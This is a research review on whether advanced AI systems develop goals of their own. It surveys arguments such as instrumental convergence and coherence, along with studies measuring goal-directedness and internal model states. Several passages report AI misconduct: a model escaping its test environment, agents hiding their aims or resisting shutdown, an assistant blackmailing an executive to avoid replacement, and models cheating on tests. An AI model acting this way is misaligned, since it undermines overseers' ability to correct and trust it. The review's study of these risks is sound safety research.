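A publicly traded company has a goal, maximising shareholder value, and takes formal actions such as appointing a chief executive, but it can't think. Its directors do the planning and get much of their information from employees. Some AI products also provide planning separately from goals. Google Maps plans journeys to destinations its users choose, and a chatbot will suggest a plan for almost any goal a user gives it.

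People can plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner, for example, can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to rob the house. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas nevertheless think it may be hard to build a strong general-purpose planner without accidentally making it goal-directed. Their human examples, a coach and a doctor, can't settle this because both have goals of their own, which they set aside for a client. The examples show that someone can plan for another person's goal, but they leave open whether a good planner could have no goals at all.

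They credit much of their thinking to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose AI services model pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as designing a part or checking another service's design, rather than as one agent that does everything. Drexler does not mean the model to dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him describing the importance of those worries as "assumed, not debated". A company could still combine many services to run a long project, and the combination might pursue a goal even if no single service did.

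### The pressure to turn tools into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver may ignore. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always leave out the step of acting, and that the resulting "tool AI" would be much safer and still extremely useful.

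The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that tools would lose to agents in the market because customers want a task done rather than advice on how to do it. A person who must approve every step also slows the work down. If the person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can't make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. A trading system that spends half its reaction time waiting for a human can therefore never become more than twice as fast. Human supervision may also stop being useful. In chess tournaments where people played with computer assistance, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

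This prediction about the market has held up well, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. Demand for autonomy explains why companies give models tools and let them work unsupervised. But customers pay for agents that pursue the customers' goals, so demand alone doesn't give any company a reason to build a system with goals of its own.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial needs. There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decide to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting is pointless, and it allows for a tie.

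A larger problem is that Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on. Such choices happen inside a calculation and don't require any preference about the outside world. Language models also acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text. So the argument that intelligence benefits from choice is sound, but it gives much less reason to expect goals than the word "agent" suggests.

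*Tools want to become agents* gives an argument that doesn't depend on the market. In its example, someone asks a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. The tool would need only an accurate view of its own abilities to recommend this, not a wish for power. The person would still have to agree.

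Some critics doubt that the distinction between predicting and acting means much. Suppose a program only rates chess moves. If someone has a robot arm play whichever move it rates highest, the program becomes a strong opponent, although nothing inside it has changed. By the same reasoning, an AI that only answers questions would become an agent once people routinely did whatever it recommended.

This argument overstates the case, because how the system arrives at its answers matters. An honest forecaster gives the answer most likely to be true, whatever the listener will do with it, while a scheming agent would give whichever answer led the listener to do what the agent wanted, and would change it if the listener became suspicious. The chess example is convincing partly because the program rates moves by whether they help to win, so the question it answers already contains a goal. A program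 that gave the chance of rain would need much more added before it steered anything.

How a system is trained affects whether capability brings goals with it. If developers spent years rewarding a system for raising a company's share price, while it took many actions a second, they would almost certainly get a powerful agent. Scoring a system's predictions against fixed data is much less likely to produce one. Today's language models fall in between, because developers reward them for results on fairly short tasks that involve limited contact with the outside world. However, training that doesn't reward outcomes might need far more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra training might produce some of the agency the method was supposed to avoid.

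### Whether long tasks require wanting

In 2023 many people observed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted dangerous agents would change their minds. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that those models were also bad at long projects, and that these were two descriptions of the same fact. Any long project runs into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system.

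A system also could not avoid this by writing out a complete plan in advance. Even in chess, a list of replies to every possible sequence of moves would be impossibly long, so the program has to check the board again after each move. In scientific research, choosing the next experiment requires interpreting the results of the last one. Whatever carries out the project must be able to detect unexpected developments and respond to them during the work.

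Wanting in this sense is close to what this report means by a goal, and Soares admits that the connection seems almost true by definition. How easily someone else can change the target matters more. An agent that overcomes every difficulty in filing an expense claim wants, in the behavioural sense, to file it. If the user then tells it to withdraw the claim, it will overcome every difficulty in withdrawing it, so the user can replace the want with one sentence. Most warnings about AI concern wants that would persist even if someone tried to replace them, and success at long tasks doesn't show that a system has wants of that kind.

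Soares makes a further claim that would close this gap, and says the essay argues for it even less. A system can do well in training by wanting things that merely correlate with what its developers reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to want good food, warmth and admiration. Their invention of birth control showed that they had never been pursuing descendants as such. If an AI with similarly mismatched wants is good at overcoming obstacles, it will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle to overcome.

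A critical review posted below Soares's essay accepts the link between long tasks and want-like behaviour but lists possibilities that the essay leaves out. A system could want to finish a project but care more about acting with integrity when the two conflict. Training could also have a human reviewer rate each hour of a six-month project by how sensible that hour's work looks. The system would then learn to do work that reviewers approve of, and it might never come to care how the project ends. Nobody knows how much worse a system trained this way would perform.

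Events since 2023 support the first half of Soares's case more than the second. Models can now complete far longer tasks and are much more persistent. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website for the 2025 book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, mentions that OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. Nobody had told the model to do this, but it was pursuing a goal that its testers had given it.

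### Instrumental convergence

An assigned goal could still lead a system to resist the people who assigned it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, argued that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running, if nobody alters the goal, and if it has more resources and knowledge. So an agent that plans well has a reason to protect itself even if no one gave it a desire to survive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts some of a capable machine's behaviour without specifying its final goal, which the orthogonality thesis leaves open.

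Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that strongly values its own continuation has a reason to end its dependence on people, because it can't be sure of continuing while they can switch it off. If it is too weak to do so, it has a reason to cooperate, or to hide its aims, until it is stronger. They also cite a 2022 mathematical result by Cohen and two other researchers. If a system maximises reward and can seize the mechanism that delivers the reward, its best strategy is to do so and then protect both the mechanism and itself.

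However, the argument assumes an agent that already has a final goal, so it can't show that capable systems will have one. The goal must also be large or lasting enough to justify extreme measures. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it more likely that at least one arrives. People don't, partly because of the expense, but also because they think of the task as getting a coffee, not as maximising the probability of getting one. If the café has burned down, they give up. An AI might learn goals with the same limits, especially if it never had a chance during training to gain anything by going beyond them.

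There are also reasons to doubt that such limits would last. Evolution never rewarded humans for caring about events centuries ahead or on the other side of the world, yet some people devote their lives to them. Companies would also like agents that can manage a business for years, and money, influence and staying in operation would be useful for a goal that large. The argument from instrumental convergence is therefore stronger for agents with long, open-ended assignments than for agents with limited tasks such as filing expenses.

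### The coherence argument

Some writers have tried to derive goals from rationality itself. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected worth, like the goal-directed system described earlier. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, explains how an agent that breaks this rule can lose money. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. They would pay a little each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for the original apple, ending up with the same apple and less money. Proponents of the argument conclude that a superintelligent system, which would presumably not let this happen to it, must be maximising something and will pursue it relentlessly.

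Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that coherence does not make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises something. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches is a perfect maximiser if we assign the value 1 to the exact series of twitches it performs and 0 to every other course of events. Nobody would ordinarily say that this robot has a goal. Concluding that a coherent system pursues something recognisable, such as money or paperclips, requires assuming from the start that it cares about something of that kind.

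The post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step, arguing that the theorems people cite do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. For example, a traveller with gaps in their preferences might be unable to rank a week in Rome against a week in Oslo, even when the week in Rome comes with ten dollars. No single set of numbers fits these attitudes, because if Rome and Oslo were exactly equal, the extra ten dollars would make Rome better. The traveller might swap Rome and ten dollars for Oslo, then swap Oslo for Rome alone, and end up ten dollars poorer. But they can avoid this loss without maximising anything if they never accept an option worse than one they have already given up.

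Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion. Shah is right that coherence permits the twitching robot, but a system that removes its own inconsistencies is unlikely to end up as one. If it values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It would then want much the same things as before and waste less effort. Similarly, a company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities gets less done than one that keeps the same chief executive. So a system that begins with something like preferences should generally become more goal-directed as it becomes more coherent.

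This pressure has an effect only if the system can detect its inconsistencies, stands to lose enough from them to make them worth fixing, cares about the loss, and can change its own preferences. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but may often be too weak to matter. That seems right, so the coherence argument gives a reason to expect vague or conflicting goals to become sharper, but no reason to expect a system without goals to acquire them.

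### What varied training favours

The newest arguments start from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (another program or a model) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever preceded a high score more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that such training naturally pushes a model toward seeking reward, because working out what the grader will score highly is a reliable strategy under almost any scoring system. The paper tests for this effect in OpenAI's o3.

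*Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This could happen because variety gives each narrow trick fewer chances to be reinforced. If developers spread 10,000 attempts over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 1,000 chances to be rewarded and reinforced, but with 10,000 kinds it has one. Figuring out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

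In the toy model, enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the threshold for dominance is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency raises the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

A trait can even spread when nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation makes the change in a trait's average level proportional to the covariance between the trait and success, which in this case means reward:

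Δ(average trait) ∝ Cov(trait, reward)

The researchers first trained a very simple system, essentially a table with the probability of each action for each prompt. They gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward, and varied how strongly that trait correlated with the quality that did. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. In a large model, persistence or an interest in the grader might spread in the same way if it usually accompanied good work.

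None of this yet shows that varied training produces goals. As a comment on *Physics of RL* points out, arithmetic is also useful across many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. Variety should favour every general skill, including honest careful work. Which skills it favours most depends on how easy each is to learn and whether the grader can be fooled. These theoretical models are still more useful than most of the older arguments, because researchers can test them. They could train copies of one AI model with the same computing budget but different amounts of variety, then compare how much reward-seeking each copy shows.

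If such training does produce reward-seeking, the system will have a goal that neither its users nor its developers intended. That would satisfy part of the definition of independence, but a system that seeks high scores has a reason to please whoever it believes is scoring it. This gives developers some influence over it, at least until it can control the scores itself.

### Which claims are about possibility

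AI experts are split between these views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed them to find out why their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from about zero to 99%, the figures given by the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the result as two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Not knowing the arguments may explain some of their confidence, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

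The camps disagree mainly about what will happen, but several of the arguments concern only what could happen. Scientist AI and decomposed agents are claims about possible designs. Shah's twitching robot shows only that a system can be coherent without having goals, and Gwern's proof that an agent can always behave like a tool is equally abstract. Soares's link between long tasks and persistence is also nearly true by definition, given what he means by "wanting". Together these arguments make a good case that a capable system need not have goals of its own, although any system that completes long projects must steer toward some target, whoever chose it.

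Gwern's prediction that customers will prefer agents has largely come true. Soares's claim that training will rarely instil the intended goal is also a prediction, as is the claim that varied training tasks favour reward-seeking. The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes is real in principle, but only observation can show how strong it is. In the case of instrumental convergence, it is close to a logical truth that survival is useful for most large goals, but whether trained systems have goals that large is an open empirical question. To answer such questions, researchers must be able to tell a system that isn't pursuing a goal from one that is pursuing it badly.

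## Measuring goal pursuit apart from capability

A system that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Success is also ambiguous, because a less capable system that tries hard can get the same score as a more capable one that makes less effort. Researchers have tried to separate ability from effort by testing how well a goal predicts a system's choices, and by measuring a system's skills first and then checking whether it uses them.

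### The maximum-entropy measure

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The score is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The calculation has five steps.

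1. List what the system observes, what it can choose, and which outcome might matter to it. Here the outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. Cheese gets +1 and no cheese gets −1.
3. Work out how something with that goal would behave at every level of success. For each level, take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single choice, the probability of action *a* is then P<sub>β</sub>(*a*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(β*U*(*b*)), where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of the action. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when β is very large the system almost always takes the best action.
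4. Find the β that best predicts what the system actually does.
5. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the actual choices, and subtract the figure for random guessing among *n* options:

Score = max<sub>β</sub> E[ln P<sub>β</sub>(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.9, so the average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Occasional lapses lower the score quickly, to only 0.19 for a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

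A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted equally well from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scores in such cases could be made negative. The maximum score also grows with the number of options and decisions, so a score means little unless the reader knows the size of the task.

When the goal is unknown, a program can search through many possible utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and the score for a known goal on a small simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it toward a cliff. Both scores fell toward zero as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the goal area instead, the score for the official goal fell even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easier goal is weaker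 evidence of pursuing it. The search score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal described that behaviour better.

### What the measure cannot see

The measure covers only outcomes that somebody thought to include. A mouse that pursues warmth perfectly may score near zero if the experimenters record only whether it gets cheese. A low score is therefore not evidence that there is no goal.

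Including too much causes the opposite problem. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly that, much like Shah's twitching robot, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal very little.

The score also applies only to the situations tested. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. And the measure can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's. Testers therefore don't have to wait for a distant outcome to detect goal pursuit, but they can't tell from these scores which goal is final.

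Most importantly, the measure does not separate effort from ability. A mouse that always wanted the cheese but misjudged its direction one time in ten would score 0.37, the same as a mouse with perfect senses that lost interest one time in ten. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of several earlier measures, including the maximum-entropy one, which Everitt helped to develop. They make the same criticism of the measure in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which compares how likely a behaviour is under two ways of generating behaviours, one more goal-directed than the other.

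### Measuring the skills first

Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead compare what a model achieves with what its own skills predict it could achieve:

Goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return predicted from skills − random return)

"Return" is the total reward on the task. For example, random choices might earn 20, and researchers might predict from a model's skills that it could earn 80. If the model earns 65, its score is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75. A model with poor skills can still score 1 by making full use of them. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's skills.

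The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. Measurements of a block's height are noisy, with a typical error of 10%, but a model may repeat them without limit.

| Task | What the model must do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
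| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

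The researchers predicted the result of information gathering by asking each model to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights of a set of blocks, picked the two that seemed tallest and calculated the height of the tower they would make. The average over 10,000 simulations was the return expected from the model's measuring skill.

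The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to report a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring the blocks.

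The scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so they received lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks and in a separate test where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests a fairly stable trait, although every test involved blocks.

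Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information-gathering task when the researchers told it to "really go for it". It did worse, particularly with five blocks, when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its skills predicted. The researchers tried these prompts on only one model and one task.

These results are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, because most leading agents now run on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The study left these models out because they often made up the environment's replies.

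### Lack of effort, or something else

A gap between a model's skills and its results can have causes other than lack of effort. For example, models often get worse as a conversation grows longer. To test whether this explained the gap, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the sub-tasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the main cause.

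Combining skills may also be a separate skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, leaves open why agents that can do each part of a task so often fail at the whole. The cause could be how language models generate text or how developers train them, and some of the apparent failures may come from tests that give no credit for near misses. Everitt and colleagues answer that their models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together, though for three of the tasks the researchers had to add a hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best.

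A model that stops measuring early may also be pursuing a different goal that its training rewarded, since developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. The method also cannot detect a model that holds back equally on the skill tests and the full task, because that model would still score 1.

The harness also affects how well a model pursues a goal. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models bargain with a simulated seller, first in ordinary chat and then with each remark as a tool call and each reply as its result. The model, the goal and the permitted actions stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is a price halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 is the buyer's target, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 0.51 in chat and 0.73 with tool calls, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 0.38 and 0.51. The tool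 format also kept the model's earlier reasoning available, but Qwen still did worse in chat when its reasoning was kept there too. Across all their tasks, the models wrote at least 42% less reasoning per decision in the tool format, so the amount of reasoning is a bad measure of how hard a model is trying.

Some models also fail to act on what they know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and gives the example of models that can describe the turn-taking solution to a coordination game but don't follow it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sometimes correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. They propose measuring how much value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own apparent beliefs. This requires estimating those beliefs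 from inside the model.

### Wrong targets and random errors

A system can also put effort into the wrong thing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in simple mazes where the model could see the whole layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. It could clearly solve these mazes, so lack of ability doesn't explain the detours. Perhaps the model goes for keys because they usually matter in the games and stories it learned from.

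Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for wrong targets by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, but much of it is variance if its wrong answers are scattered. A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal should show a lot of bias. But in tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered.

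Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their findings are useful evidence against assuming that every failure serves a purpose, but they support only a limited forecast. Variance can make up a larger share of the error even as total error falls, and most of the tasks were questions or programming problems that gave a model little opportunity to pursue a rival goal. Consistent errors are also ambiguous, because a false belief can produce them as easily as a wrong goal can.

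*Active Inference*, the 2026 proposal mentioned earlier, would avoid some of this guesswork by using agents that store beliefs and preferences separately, so that a researcher could change an agent's preferences without changing its beliefs. It measures agency by "empowerment", the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what the agent will observe next. Empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, if three actions reliably lead to three different observations, and zero if all three lead to the same one. This is closer to a measure of access than of goal pursuit, because an agent could have great influence over its surroundings without having a goal to use it for. The method is also hard to apply to language models, which have no separate list of preferences to read.

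### Measuring propensities

More capability generally helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. A very cautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would gamble on the $500, even if both could calculate the averages.

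They therefore give each question an "ideal band" with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The chance that a system with propensity θ answers correctly is

P(correct) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, *a* sets how steep the edges of the band are, and *A* makes the highest probability equal to 1. Removing the upper limit gives a standard formula for capability. To keep ability from affecting the results, the researchers wrote easy questions and estimated each model's θ from its answers.

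GPT-4o and o1 both scored −1.34 without special instructions, on a scale from roughly −3 (reckless) to +3 (extremely cautious). A version of Llama 3.2 scored −2.79. Instructions to be more or less cautious shifted most models' scores in the expected direction, so a score describes how a model behaves under a particular prompt more than it describes a fixed trait. Adding measures of propensity to measures of capability improved predictions of which questions a model would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks, but only by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It made no clear improvement on familiar benchmarks.

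The traits in that study, which also included introversion and a preference for red over blue, have little to do with independent action. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including the needs for power and achievement. It provides 8,376 test questions but does not use them to score any AI system. The questions also need more work. When a second AI model judged which range of propensity each question called for, it matched the intended range exactly only 30.5% of the time, though it was usually close.

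The UK AI Security Institute's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more worrying behaviour. It ran 23 models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, through 11 scenarios in which they could do something their users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation that the assistant be discontinued. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios and measured how much each one changed the odds of misbehaviour, rather than reporting how often each model misbehaved. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% count as about equal on this measure, because both roughly double the odds.

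Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. These included a threat to replace the system and a conflict between its goal and its users' wishes. The other six included irrelevant padding and the date. The strategic features accounted for about half of the variation explained by all twelve, and this share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. But more capable models tended to react more strongly to conflicts between their goals and people's.

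The models misbehaved about as often whether or not the misbehaviour would work. This is evidence that they weren't weighing outcomes, since a model that does so should stop hiding a message when hiding it achieves nothing. But the researchers had adjusted the scenarios until misbehaviour appeared, and some models wrote that they thought they were being tested. The cues about whether an action would work were also subtler than the cues about threats and conflicts. Järviniemi and colleagues don't know whether the models understood those subtler cues, and a model that weighs outcomes could still misbehave if it wrongly believed its action would succeed.

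## Evidence from inside models on whether internal states drive action

Davidson's test of action calls for evidence from inside a system, because behaviour alone often can't show whether a belief or plan caused it. This evidence is easier to get from a neural network than from a brain, because researchers can record every number the network computes, change any of them and rerun the same situation.

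### Reading a state and changing it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often use a linear probe to read a state from these activations. They record activations in many situations, label each situation with the fact they want to detect, such as whether an agent is holding a key, and fit a list of weights *w<sub>k</sub>* for each possible answer *k*. For each answer, the probe multiplies the activations *g* by the matching weights and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. If the probe is also accurate in new situations, the activations contain information about that fact.

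The network may not use that information, however. A car's fuel gauge is a good guide to how far the car can go, but moving the needle by hand won't take the car any farther. To find out whether a state causes behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. One way is to add the weights for a chosen answer to the activations, which is a form of steering:

*g*′ = *g* + *w<sub>k</sub>*

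Researchers can also replace a model's activations with ones recorded in a different situation. Because any large change can disrupt a network, careful researchers also try random changes of the same size. If the targeted change produces the expected behaviour and the random changes mostly don't, the state is probably a cause of that behaviour. A failed edit is harder to interpret, since the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network or changed it in the wrong way.

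### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so thinking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no built-in way to predict what a move would do, so it might have learned only habits.

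The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The probes used one square's numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the future moves and the probes were only reading them.

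The answers, drawn as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at a time, extending them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the arrows became better predictions of its later moves.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally chose the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. Edits to the third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time when they concerned the agent's own path and 80.6% when they concerned the path of a box. Random edits of similar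 strength succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, though the first figure varied widely between random edits.

This is strong evidence that the plans caused the moves. It also shows that rewarding a network for results can produce planning that nobody designed. But the agent still put every box on a target after a successful edit, so the researchers had changed how it pursued its goal but not the goal itself. The study therefore reveals little about how the network represents its goal, if at all. The network is also small and plays only one game. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

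### Emotion concepts and blackmail

A language model has no board to map its plans onto, so researchers need another way to decide what to look for. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They fed the stories back into the model and extracted the pattern of activations typical of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

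The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose toward a lethal one and changed nothing else, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a philosophical assessment of such studies, reports that the main dimension along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

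The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. It tended to choose the activity that made the vectors for pleasant emotions more active, and strengthening such a vector while the model read about an activity made the model favour that activity more. This part of the study is the most relevant to goals because the vectors work somewhat like the stored values of outcomes, which a goal-directed system uses to choose its actions.

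The best-known result comes from a test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and that steering it the opposite way lowered the rate to 0%. These figures show that the desperation pattern can cause blackmail, but they don't measure how often it causes harm in ordinary use, since the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

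A change that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to raise the rate in one direction and lower it in the other. Moderately strengthening the anger vector increased blackmail, but strengthening it further led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Anthropic found a similar pattern in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failed attempt, and strengthening it made the model more likely to write code that cheated the tests.

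These states are mostly short-lived. The vectors encode whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is about to write, and during a story they track the character's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, and again when it reasoned about its own deadline. The study therefore shows that a passing state can change what a model does in a given situation, but it does not identify a lasting goal, such as avoiding replacement, that persists across situations.

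### Whether "desperation" is the right word

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts rather than emotions, even purely functional ones. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and these changes are part of the fear. But Claude's network performs the same fixed sequence of computations whichever emotion vector is active. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to someone else, such as a user or a fictional character. On this view, successful steering doesn't prove much about emotion, because a model trained to predict human writing has to use emotion concepts.

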